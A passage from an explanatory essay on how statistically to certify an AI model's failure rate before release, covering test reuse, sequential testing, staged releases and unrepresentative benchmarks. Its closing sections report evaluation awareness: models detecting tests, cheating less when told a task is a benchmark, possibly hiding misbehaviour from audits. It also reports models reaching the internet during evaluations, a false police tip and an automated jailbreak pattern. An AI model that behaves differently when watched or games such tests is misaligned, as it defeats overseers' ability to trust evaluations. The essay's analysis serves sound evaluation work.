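The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data. It limits how much any single held-out case influences the answers, so the developer can't gradually tailor a model to the set's quirks. The number of questions the program can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of the questions draw on the budget. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result, and in a second experiment with 20 informative attributes, it still let the analyst find a good classifier.

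The method is much less useful for a limit of 0.1%. The experiment used a threshold of 0.04, so an answer could be off by four percentage points, 40 times the limit. The theorem behind the method requires more than 11 billion held-out cases to track 20 versions to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants in their proof for direct use, and they ran their experiment with less noise than the proof requires, but a developer with 2,000 prompts could not meet even a far smaller requirement.

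Another idea from the same paper suits release tests better. The fewer different results a test can return, the fewer different versions a developer can build in response. If the test reveals only pass or fail, and the developer stops at the first pass, the only way to reach the 20th version is through 19 fails in a row. The 20 versions are then effectively fixed in advance, so the 5,989 clean cases calculated above are still enough. This works only if the staff see neither the failed prompts nor the failure counts, so they need a separate set of prompts for finding and fixing problems.

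### The Ladder

Competitions need to publish scores, but the leaderboard only has to be right about the best entry so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm uses this. It calculates each new entry's error rate on the hidden test and compares it with the record, which is the lowest error rate so far. If the new rate is lower by more than a fixed step, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and publishes it as the new record. Otherwise it shows the old record again, and the contestant learns only that the entry was not a clear improvement.

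If the step is one percentage point, an error rate can fall by a full step only about 100 times between 100% and 0%, however many entries people submit. Most answers therefore reveal almost nothing, and the majority-vote attack has little information to use. The error of the published record is proven to be at most of order (log k/n)^(1/3), even if contestants adapt to every answer.

The Ladder's error shrinks slowly as tests grow, and halving it takes about eight times as many cases. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduced this to less than six times with a randomised version. No method can beat an error of order √(log k/n) for k entries and n cases, because the best score is partly due to luck even when nobody adapts entries to earlier scores. The Ladder limits the error from such adaptation but does not remove this ordinary winner's curse.

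Blum and Hardt also give a version in which the step is one standard error, calculated from the two entries' results on the same cases. It publishes a score only if the improvement exceeds that step. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, its scores stayed close to the true values, while an ordinary leaderboard's scores drifted far from them. Blum and Hardt warn that this method needs error rates not too close to zero, so it does not suit a release test with one or two failures.

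### How much damage ordinary reuse does

Evidence from practice is more reassuring than the attacks. Researchers repeated the original collection process to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that the field had used for years. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 test and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet test. Fregonara and colleagues attribute these drops largely to differences between the old and new images, not to overfitting to the old tests. Models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one.

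A study of more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, likewise found little severe overfitting from ordinary use of the leaderboards. Blum and Hardt had examined one of these competitions, in which 200 teams submitted 1,785 usable entries predicting photo quality. The leading entries did slightly worse on the public leaderboard than on the private data that decided the final ranking, whereas overfitting would have made them do better on the public leaderboard. Replacing Kaggle's leaderboard with the Ladder barely changed the order of the top ten.

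Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who pursue only clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder algorithm themselves. Similarity between models may also help, because chance produces smaller differences between the scores of models that make the same mistakes.

In October 2026, Fregonara and colleagues studied what happens when researchers choose a model's settings by its score on the same test they use to report its accuracy. Textbooks forbid this, but the paper cites the code and papers of several well-known models as evidence that it happens. The team trained 36,000 models, using eight designs on each of two image-style tests and three language tests. For each design and test, they did 30 runs. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and selected one by its test score and one by its score on separate validation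 data. They measured the inflation in reported accuracy as the difference between the test scores of the two selected models.

Tuning on the test instead of on validation data raised every design's score slightly. The average gain was between 0.08 and 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and between 1.3 and 2.8 points on RTE, the smallest language dataset. In 35 of the 40 combinations of design and test, the gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. When all the designs were tuned on the test, their average ranking stayed the same on three of the five tests, and on each of the other two, one pair of designs with nearly equal scores swapped places. The comparison became unfair when only one design was tuned on the test, which let it overtake a competitor in 18 of the 40 combinations.

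Random search does not react to earlier results, so it is a mild form of reuse. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a person or program that adjusts the settings after each score might inflate the score more than random search does.

The evidence supports reusing a test to decide which version is better, but gives much weaker support for reusing it to decide whether a version is below a release limit of 0.1%. The best CIFAR-10 design made errors on 4.64% of images when tuned on validation data and appeared to make errors on 4.53% when tuned on the test. That difference of 0.11 points would matter little to someone choosing an image classifier, but it is larger than the hypothetical developer's entire limit.

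### When there are several ways to be best

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, question whether the reassuring experience with reusing single-score tests extends to tests with several criteria. Suppose three successive versions of a model have failure rates of 10% on fraud and 90% on privacy, then 40% on both, then 90% on fraud and 10% on privacy. The second version has the best average so far, and the third has the best score so far for anyone who cares only about privacy. Few entries set a new record when there is one fixed score, but many more do when there are several criteria and users weight them differently. Each new record reveals something about the hidden test.

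In the worst case, the test size needed to track the best score under every possible weighting of the criteria provably grows with log k when the number of criteria is fixed, as with the Ladder. But the required size grows exponentially with the number of criteria, and once that number reaches a constant multiple of log k, the size grows with √k. This is true even if only the identity of the approximately best model is published, without any scores.

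The next table applies these growth rates to a rise from 100 to 10,000 submissions, with the required accuracy unchanged. It ignores constants, so it does not give actual test sizes.

| What the developer does or sees | Test size grows with | Increase from 100 to 10,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes all versions in advance | log k | 2 times |
| Sees only the best single score, through the Ladder | log k | 2 times |
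| Sees the best score under any weighting of many criteria | √k | 10 times |
| Sees every exact score and reacts to it | k | 100 times |

Allouah and Duchi then attacked stored results from four public tests of language models, each with five to ten criteria. They chose two models with complementary strengths and created thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigned each prompt to one of the two models. They submitted up to 32,768 routers per test. They then used the feedback to build a final router, the only submission that depended on earlier results, which sent each prompt to the model that most of the promising routers had chosen.

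One form of feedback published a router's overall score only when it set a new record. The other published a router's scores on all criteria unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A *false winner* is a final router that ranks first against the genuine models on the reused part of the test but not on a held-out part.

| Test | False winners, several criteria | False winners, single score |
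|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61% |
| Average | 95% | 49% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out part in any of the 250 trials run on each test. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, but that does not protect a given set of questions while people keep submitting to it. Publishing only results that beat every earlier submission by a margin reduced false winners. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a percentage point reduced them to 67% with several criteria and 8% with a single score. Larger margins also hid real improvements.

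These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi say they do not know how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. A team that trains 20 versions in good faith does not submit thousands of random combinations. But a team that studies 40 metrics after every run gets much more detailed feedback than single-score leaderboards gave in the reassuring studies, so those studies cannot show how safe that practice is.

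### Splitting the data again and again

Automatic prompt search is somewhere between ordinary development and an attack. A program writes many candidate prompts or configurations for a model, scores them on test items, and keeps refining the best. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SIREN for reporting a score after such a search.

When the search ends, the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of items that the search never used. SIREN randomly splits this pool in two. It scores the candidates on one half, uses those scores to give better candidates more weight, and then calculates the candidates' weighted average score on the other half. Within each split, no item is used both to set the weights and to measure performance. In the experiments, SIREN averaged the results over ten random splits. Its confidence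 interval also accounts for the uncertainty in choosing among the candidates, which an ordinary interval around the winner's score leaves out.

With a large enough pool of independent items, these intervals reach their stated confidence, and they can hold for several models and search budgets at once. The shortlist must stay fixed, and the weights must change smoothly with the scores. Picking the top candidate in each split violates the smoothness condition. In a simulation with nearly tied candidates, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 89.8% of the time when the top candidate was picked, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% when smooth weights were used.

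The guarantee covers the weighted mixture of candidates, which may differ from the single candidate a developer would release. In the main experiments, a candidate with 35% accuracy got only about 11% more weight than one with 25%, so the score SIREN reported was close to the plain average of the shortlist. On mathematics and law questions, the winner's score on the pool exceeded SIREN's target by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues note that such gaps can include the difference between reporting the winner and reporting the mixture.

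Another method in the same experiments gives a better estimate of the actual optimism. It picked the single best candidate on one half of the pool and scored it on the other half, again over ten splits. The winner's score on the full pool was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the score from this method. Even this gap slightly overstates the optimism, because choosing with half the data finds a somewhat worse candidate.

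SIREN is therefore useful for scores in the tens of percent. In a release test without failures, every candidate would get the same weight and the confidence interval would shrink to zero width, as it does with the normal approximation. The developer would instead have to freeze one candidate and calculate the exact bound from the unused pool.

### When the winner's luck counts against the update

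Reusing a test is not always harmful. Suppose the developer has picked the best of its 20 versions, with 0.46% failures on the 1,000 prompts, and then trains an update to it. If both have a true failure rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the update will average 1% on those prompts and look worse than the version it replaces. The earlier version's lucky score makes it harder for the update to look like an improvement.

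In November 2026, Chen and Li proved that this protection can be exact. They compare the update with the selected model in a one-sided McNemar test at the 5% level. An update that is no better than the selected model passes at most 5% of the time, even though the developer chose that model using the same items. This limit holds no matter how many errors the original versions share.

The proof assumes that the items are independent and that each answer is marked either right or wrong, by the same rule in both rounds. It also assumes that the developer chose the version with the highest score and settled ties by a fixed rule. Most importantly, the method for updating each version, including its training data and random seeds, must not depend on the results of the selection test. A repair designed from the failures in that test breaks this condition, and Chen and Li give an example in which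 the guarantee no longer holds once the test is used to choose the update.

Reusing test items reduces the number of new answers needed to compare two models. The developer already has the selected model's answers, so each reused item needs only one new answer, while a fresh item needs one from each model. With 256 new answers, the developer can compare the models on 256 reused items or 128 fresh ones.

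In the banking experiment, which used that budget, the reused test accepted 22 of 24 updates trained to help and none of 24 trained in ways likely to do harm. A test on fresh items accepted 21 of the first group and none of the second. In a second experiment, on word forms, Chen and Li accepted 26 of 32 helpful updates when they combined reused and fresh items, and 28 when they used fresh items alone. The benefit of the extra pairs and the bias from the winner's luck roughly cancelled out, so neither experiment showed that reuse leads to better decisions.

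The result is also of little use to the hypothetical developer. If the selected model passed all 2,000 prompts, the update has no failures to correct, so the test cannot show an improvement. The protection also disappears when the developer chooses the best of 20 new versions and compares it with last year's model on the same prompts used to choose it. Luck in the selection then favors the new model, so the developer needs prompts that were not used in the selection.

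## When to stop testing and how to release in stages

A developer whose model fails one test can draw fresh prompts and try again. Suppose each test has 1,000 cases, the model passes only if it fails none of them, and the developer releases it after the first pass. A model that fails on 0.1% of cases passes a single test 37% of the time (0.999^1,000). It fails five fresh tests in a row 10% of the time (0.63^5), so it passes at least one of the five 90% of the time.

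A larger test slows this down but does not prevent it. With the full 2,995 cases, the same model still has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five attempts. This is like picking the luckiest of 20 versions, except that one model gets many chances.

### Checking the bound after every batch

The developer can make the same mistake within one long test. Suppose it runs 1,000 cases at a time, recalculates the exact 95% upper bound from all the cases so far, and releases the model as soon as the bound falls below 0.1%. A model exactly at that limit would pass within 5,000 cases about 7% of the time, within 10,000 about 10%, and within 20,000 about 14%. If the developer kept testing indefinitely, the model would be certain to pass eventually.

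A developer who recomputes a 95% confidence bound as results come in, and stops testing when it looks good, can be wrong more than 5% of the time. Each bound is wrong at most 5% of the time at its own sample size, but different test runs go wrong at different sizes. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) calls this kind of peeking a form of p-hacking, because an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen before anyone sees the data.

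The simplest remedy is to fix the number of cases and the number of tolerated failures in advance. Staff may look at the results along the way, but they may stop early only to reject the model, since rejecting it early cannot raise the chance of a false pass.

A developer who wants the option of another attempt can divide the 5% among the attempts. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026), a paper on control systems, gives each new test a smaller share, so the shares never add up to more than the total, however many tests follow. With its formula, the first zero-failure test would need about 3,700 cases, the second 5,030 and the third 5,780. The guarantee still holds if the developer repairs the model between attempts, provided each attempt uses fresh prompts.

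### Wald's sequential test

A test with a fixed number of cases wastes some of them when a model is clearly good or clearly bad. The statistician Abraham Wald developed an alternative during the Second World War, and *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials* (2023) credits his 1945 paper as the origin of methods that remain valid whenever testing stops.

Wald's test updates a likelihood ratio after every case, starting at 1. If the dangerous failure rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, each failure doubles the ratio and each clean case lowers it by about 0.05%. The developer releases the model if the ratio falls to 1/20, rejects it if the ratio rises to 20, and otherwise runs another case. Without failures, the model passes after 5,987 cases, and each failure adds about 1,390 more. Five failures in the first 900 cases are enough to reject the model.

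This rule passes a model at the 0.1% limit at most 5% of the time. Release requires the inverse of the ratio to reach 20. The inverse starts at 1, and if the model's true rate is 0.1%, its average stays at 1 after every case. Because the inverse is never negative, its average would exceed 1 if it reached 20 more than one time in 20. The 5% bound holds no matter when or how often the developer checks the results. By the same reasoning, a model with a true rate of 0.05% fails at most 5% of the time.

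A fixed test with the same two error rates needs about 31,400 cases and allows up to 22 failures. Wald's test needs an average of about 7,000 cases for a model that fails 0.01% of the time, 18,000 for one that fails 0.05% of the time, and 15,000 for one that fails 0.1% of the time. It needs the most cases, 28,000 on average, when the failure rate is about 0.07%. A single run can need many more cases than that, which makes the test awkward for a company with a launch date.

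### Confidence sequences

Wald's test ends in a decision. A developer who also wants to publish an upper bound and update it after every case can use a *confidence sequence*. *Universal Inference* (2019) defines this as an infinite series of intervals that are all valid simultaneously, so at 95% confidence, the probability that any of them excludes the true rate is at most 5%.

*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) explains how confidence sequences correspond to sequential tests. The developer can build a confidence sequence from Wald's argument. For each candidate limit on the failure rate, it averages the probability of its results over all rates between zero and that candidate, instead of choosing one acceptable rate. It then divides this average by the probability of the results at the candidate itself. The developer rules out the candidate once this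 ratio reaches 20. The upper bound is the highest rate it has not ruled out.

For n clean cases and a small candidate limit L, the ratio is approximately

(e^x − 1)/x, where x = n × L

This reaches 20 when x is about 4.5, so the upper bound after n clean cases is about 4.5/n, compared with 3/n by the rule of three. The developer's 2,000 clean cases would give an upper bound of 0.23% instead of 0.15%. The table compares the number of cases needed to support the 0.1% limit.

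| Failures so far | Cases needed if fixed in advance | Cases needed with the confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 4,510 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 6,850 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 8,850 |
| 5 | 10,510 | 14,080 |
| 12 | 19,440 | 24,700 |

The confidence sequence lets the developer stop at whichever row the results reach first, without choosing one in advance. For a clean record, this requires about 1,500 extra cases.

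The number of test cases needed depends heavily on the formula. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps sampling a model's answers to a prompt until the interval for the failure rate lies entirely on one side of a limit. Its formula would need about 3.4 million cases without a failure to put the interval below 0.1%. Most of these are needed because the formula relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for as much random variation as in a coin toss, far more than rare failures produce. Even at a fixed sample size, Hoeffding's inequality would need 1.5 million cases. Ray and Thakkar avoid much of this excess with a sequence that adapts to the variation in the data.

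When the testing budget is small, a valid rule for stopping early may never take effect. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) tried to stop sampling an AI agent's answers to a question once the most common answer was certain. At 95% confidence, its formula would not allow stopping even after 52 identical answers in a row. The budget was 20 answers per question, so the certified rule never stopped sampling early. A rule without the guarantee could stop after nine answers.

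### The first users as test cases

Releasing the model to a small share of users continues the test on real requests. If the hypothetical developer sends 1% of its million daily conversations to the new model, it collects 10,000 real cases a day. Three days and 30,000 cases without a failure would put an upper bound of about 0.01% on the failure rate. If the staff check the results every hour and might expand the release at any moment, the confidence sequence requires about 45,000 conversations without a failure, or four and a half days.

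Failures in a staged release harm real people. At the 0.1% limit, a release to 1% of traffic would produce ten harmful conversations a day, so it should follow the test on prepared prompts, not replace it. The developer also needs a rule for withdrawing the model, which Wald's test can provide. With an acceptable rate of 0.01% and a dangerous rate of 0.1%, two failures in the first 1,780 conversations, a little over four hours of traffic, would push the likelihood ratio above 20.

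The bound also holds only if someone notices the failures. A user who asked for a harmful answer and got it has no reason to report it. If the developer's monitoring catches only one failure in ten, 30,000 conversations with no known failure support a bound of 0.1%, not 0.01%.

The early users also have to resemble the later ones. Volunteers for a preview may be more forgiving or more technical than the public. Choosing 1% of accounts at random gives a representative sample of current users, but not of attackers who arrive after the full launch. One person's conversations resemble each other, so 10,000 conversations from 500 heavy users provide much less evidence than one conversation each from 10,000 people.

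### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the pilot reaches 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews only a sample, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly reviews of a sample, while ABC News reports that the sample is 10% of prescriptions each month.

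The pilot has published no error counts, but the ordinary bound shows how much each stage could establish. If the physicians found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 3%. No errors in 500 would lower it to about 0.6%. However, physicians in the first stage can stop a bad prescription before it reaches anyone, so that stage measures the AI's judgement, not the harm it causes. If the 500 patients include the first 100, only 400 receive a prescription that no physician approved beforehand. If none of those 400 were harmed, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be 0.75%.

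To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If physicians would reject 8% of an AI's prescriptions, it still has an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 cases. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations so far. If the system's true agreement rate is 96%, it has a 79% chance of meeting the target on 100 cases. The requirement for no serious adverse events is stricter in principle, but if one patient in 1,000 suffered such an event, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among 500 patients.

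The two stages last at least four and eight weeks, to give side effects time to appear. But if the company could extend a stage until the running agreement rate happened to reach 95%, the pilot would have the same flaw as the test that the developer checks after every batch.

In the third stage, finding no errors in a sample of 100 prescriptions supports the same 3% upper bound on the error rate as in the first stage. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five were wrong, a random 10% sample would miss all five 59% of the time. The extra review of side effects should catch some of the errors that hurt someone, but not a treatment that merely fails to work.

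An earlier Utah pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, has larger stages. Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a physician to review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Physicians then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. If they found no errors, the results would support an upper bound on the error rate of 1.2% after the first stage and 0.24% after the second. The agreement lists how often the AI and physicians agree as a benchmark but sets no minimum.

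In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. State officials refused because physicians were still approving every renewal, and said the AI must show "consistent safety" before the next phase (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). After about three months, the state reported no serious safety incidents but considered it too early for firm conclusions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

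### Failures that surface months later

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and that nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. A count of known failures in August would have missed it.

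Such delays matter most in a short release stage. Suppose the hypothetical developer eventually notices every failure, with exponentially distributed delays that average 60 days. By the end of a three-day release to 1% of users, it would have noticed only about 2.5% of the failures so far. Its 30,000 conversations with no known failure would support an upper bound of about 0.4% on the failure rate, which is four times the limit and 40 times the 0.01% bound that ignores the delays.

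The developer can correct for the delay before failures surface by waiting long enough before counting a conversation as clean, or by estimating from past incidents what share of failures surfaces within a given time. Both methods require keeping the release small for longer. Searching the logs shortens the delay, but only for failures that the search can detect.

The failure rate from a search should also be calculated over the right set of runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that found four incidents in which models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations, or about one per 120 million transcripts. But all four happened in evaluations from one outside partner, where a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Most of the other transcripts presumably came from runs without that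 error, so the relevant failure rate is the rate among the misconfigured runs, and it could be far higher.

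## Whether the test cases resemble real use

The developer's 0.15% bound applies only to the population that its 2,000 prompts came from. If the staff wrote every prompt in English and the model gives harmful answers only in Swahili, the test finds no failures however many prompts it includes, but the failure rate in use depends on how many people write in Swahili. A bound on the failure rate in deployment therefore requires an assumption about how the test prompts relate to the prompts users send.

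### What a 1% gap in coverage costs

The simplest such assumption concerns coverage. Let u be the share of real conversations of a kind that the test never sampled, and assume that the rest resemble the test cases. At worst, every conversation of the untested kind fails, so the guaranteed bound is

(1 − u) × test bound + u

If u is 1%, this gives 0.99 × 0.15% + 1%, or about 1.15%. The developer could then rule out only rates above 11,500 harmful conversations a day, rather than above 1,500. Ten times as many prompts of the old kind would lower the bound to 1.015%, and no number of them could bring it below 1%. A hundred clean prompts of the untested kind would instead lower the bound to about 0.22%, even with 97.5% confidence in each of the two parts so that both hold together.

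The developer may have grounds for a milder assumption. If untested conversations fail at most ten times as often as tested ones, the bound is 0.16%, and if they fail at most a hundred times as often, it is 0.30%. The clean test provides no evidence for either multiple, so the developer would need other evidence, such as an earlier model's failures on both kinds of request.

The share u is easier to measure. Staff can draw random conversations from an earlier model's logs and check whether the test covers each one. If it covers all of the first 300, u is below about 1%. To support the 0.1% limit this way, the developer would need about 7,400 clean test prompts, as well as 7,400 randomly drawn conversations that the test covers without exception. A developer with that many real conversations would do better to use them as the test.

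### Reweighting by traffic share

A test often includes every important kind of request, but in the wrong proportions. The developer can then calculate a failure rate for each kind and average the rates, weighting each by that kind's share of real traffic. The figures below are invented.

| Kind of request | Test cases | Failures | Share of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 200 | 0 | 90% |
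| Medical questions | 800 | 4 | 9% |
| Requests for dangerous help | 1,000 | 20 | 1% |

The model failed on 24 of the 2,000 cases, or 1.2%. Weighted by traffic, its failure rate is 0.9 × 0% + 0.09 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 2% = 0.065%, which is below the limit.

That estimate depends mostly on the 200 everyday questions. With no failures among them, the upper bound on their failure rate is 1.5%, and such questions make up 90% of traffic. Even if the developer knew the other two rates exactly, the upper bound for all traffic would be 1.4%. The 2,000 cases have an effective sample size of only about 246 by a standard formula, which divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. The developer would need about 7,700 everyday questions without a failure to bring the overall bound under 0.1%, and adding dangerous requests would barely change it.

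Reweighting doesn't work for a kind of request with no test cases, because there is no rate to weight. It also assumes that the test cases within each kind resemble real requests. Staff may write medical questions in full sentences while patients paste in laboratory results, and changing the weight of the medical category can't correct for that. Each kind's share of traffic can also change after release, particularly if the new model can do something that attracts new users.

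### Two public benchmarks and 9,089 real queries

Kaur measured how far AdvBench and a similar public set, HarmBench, are from ordinary use by comparing them with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Kaur converted each text into a list of numbers in two ways. One method counts words, giving rare words more weight, and the other uses a small neural network that gives sentences with similar meanings similar numbers.

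Benchmark prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to real queries. The average similarity between benchmark prompts was 0.18 by the word-based measure and 0.19 by the neural measure, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 between a benchmark prompt and a real query. Two other measures, which compare whole collections, also separated the benchmarks from the queries. By these measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so combining them does not produce a sample of real traffic.

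These figures show that the benchmarks are unrepresentative of ordinary use, but not how far a failure rate measured on them would be from the real one. Two texts can share few words and still be equally likely to cause a failure. The ratio of about three also partly reflects the variety of real queries, since a recipe request has little in common with most other queries.

Kaur's more important caveat is that LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary users, while the benchmarks imitate attackers. A benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Testing that resemblance would take a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. Kaur considers building such a collection more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

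### Attackers who choose their prompts

Even a perfect sample of traffic doesn't measure the risk from an attacker. It gives the average failure rate for requests drawn at random, whereas an attacker searches for a prompt that works and then repeats it. Suppose the attacker finds a prompt that gets a harmful answer 2% of the time. With 150 independent tries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 95%. Those tries add about three failures to the day's million conversations, which raises the average failure rate by only 0.0003 percentage points.

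To assess the risk from attackers, the developer needs the probability that someone with a stated level of skill and a stated budget of time, money and attempts gets at least one harmful answer. If the attacker settles on one prompt that produces a harmful answer with probability p and tries it k times, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The value of p is hard to estimate because it depends on how well the attacker searches for prompts. Forecasts of the worst prompt, like those of Jones and colleagues, cover only prompts from the population already sampled, but an attacker can invent prompts outside it.

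The alternative is to run the search. Because a whole red-team campaign counts as one trial, ten independent campaigns without a success leave an upper bound of 26% on the chance that the next one succeeds. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 such campaigns. Even a small chance per attacker can be too much when there are many attackers. If 500 people each have an independent 1% chance, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds, and that person can publish the method.

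Test campaigns also have to be as strong as the attacks they represent. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends testing safeguards against the strongest credible attack under a defined budget, including any software the attacker would build. In one test of GPT-5.5, experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used a coding agent to write software that applied the pattern automatically at every turn. A test using only simple prompts could not have supported a claim that the safeguards resist this kind of attack.

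Test results depend on the attacker's budget as well as skill. In the institute's tests of hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI therefore suggests reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. At one cent a try, an attack that works once in 1,000 tries costs about $10 per success, so an attack that rarely works can still be affordable. But testing with a budget far larger than real attackers have would exaggerate the danger.

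### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently as a result. Suppose a model recognises 99% of test prompts and never fails on those, but fails 1% of the time when it takes a request to be real. Its failure rate in the test is 0.01%, so a test of 2,000 prompts would find no failures 82% of the time. A test of a million prompts would measure that rate precisely but still understate the failure rate in real use by a factor of 100.

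Current models are good at distinguishing tests from real use when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use and asked 12 models which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best. The result depends partly on the choice of real transcripts. Which model wrote them accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings, and all the judging models tended to find Claude's transcripts more like real use.

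The tests that developers use for release decisions can be even easier for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests. Many of the tests were recognisable from their exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py.

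A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But a model can recognise a test without saying so. A simple classifier using only the models' internal activity could partly separate test prompts from real ones in all six models that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined.

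A model's behavior in a test may depend more on what it infers the test is for than on whether it detects that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's objective shifted its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect objectives shifted it in opposite directions.

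In an informal experiment that fits this pattern, peralice gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, November 2026). Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The line tells the model what the benchmark measures as well as that it is a test, so the drop does not contradict Hsu and Arnesen. The result comes from one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

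Anthropic also checks its models' internals for evaluation awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports that 43% of automated audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for this awareness, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 means that the internal evidence links the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. cheema objects that the card does not report whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without knowing the direction of the effect, a reader cannot correct the failure rate at all.

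Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. It still concludes, partly from its alignment assessment, that the company's models are unlikely to have a severe, pervasive and undetected tendency to misbehave. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the report, without separate access to the models.

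In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz disputes the company's claim that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines the assessment. He argues that it does so much more if the model is dangerous, since a dangerous model has more to hide. A clean result from a procedure that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones would ordinarily divide the odds of danger by nine. If half of the dangerous models it would have flagged recognise the audit and behave well until it ends, a clean result divides the odds by only 1.6. Testing the procedure on a positive control that doesn't try to hide would not reveal this loss.

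Evaluators sometimes give up on a behavioural result because the model appeared to recognise the tests. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment for this reason. In other cases, evaluators publish the result along with how often the model recognised the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead to retraining or block its release, and the model still answered almost everything correctly. OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning showed clear signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples.

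### Replaying real conversations

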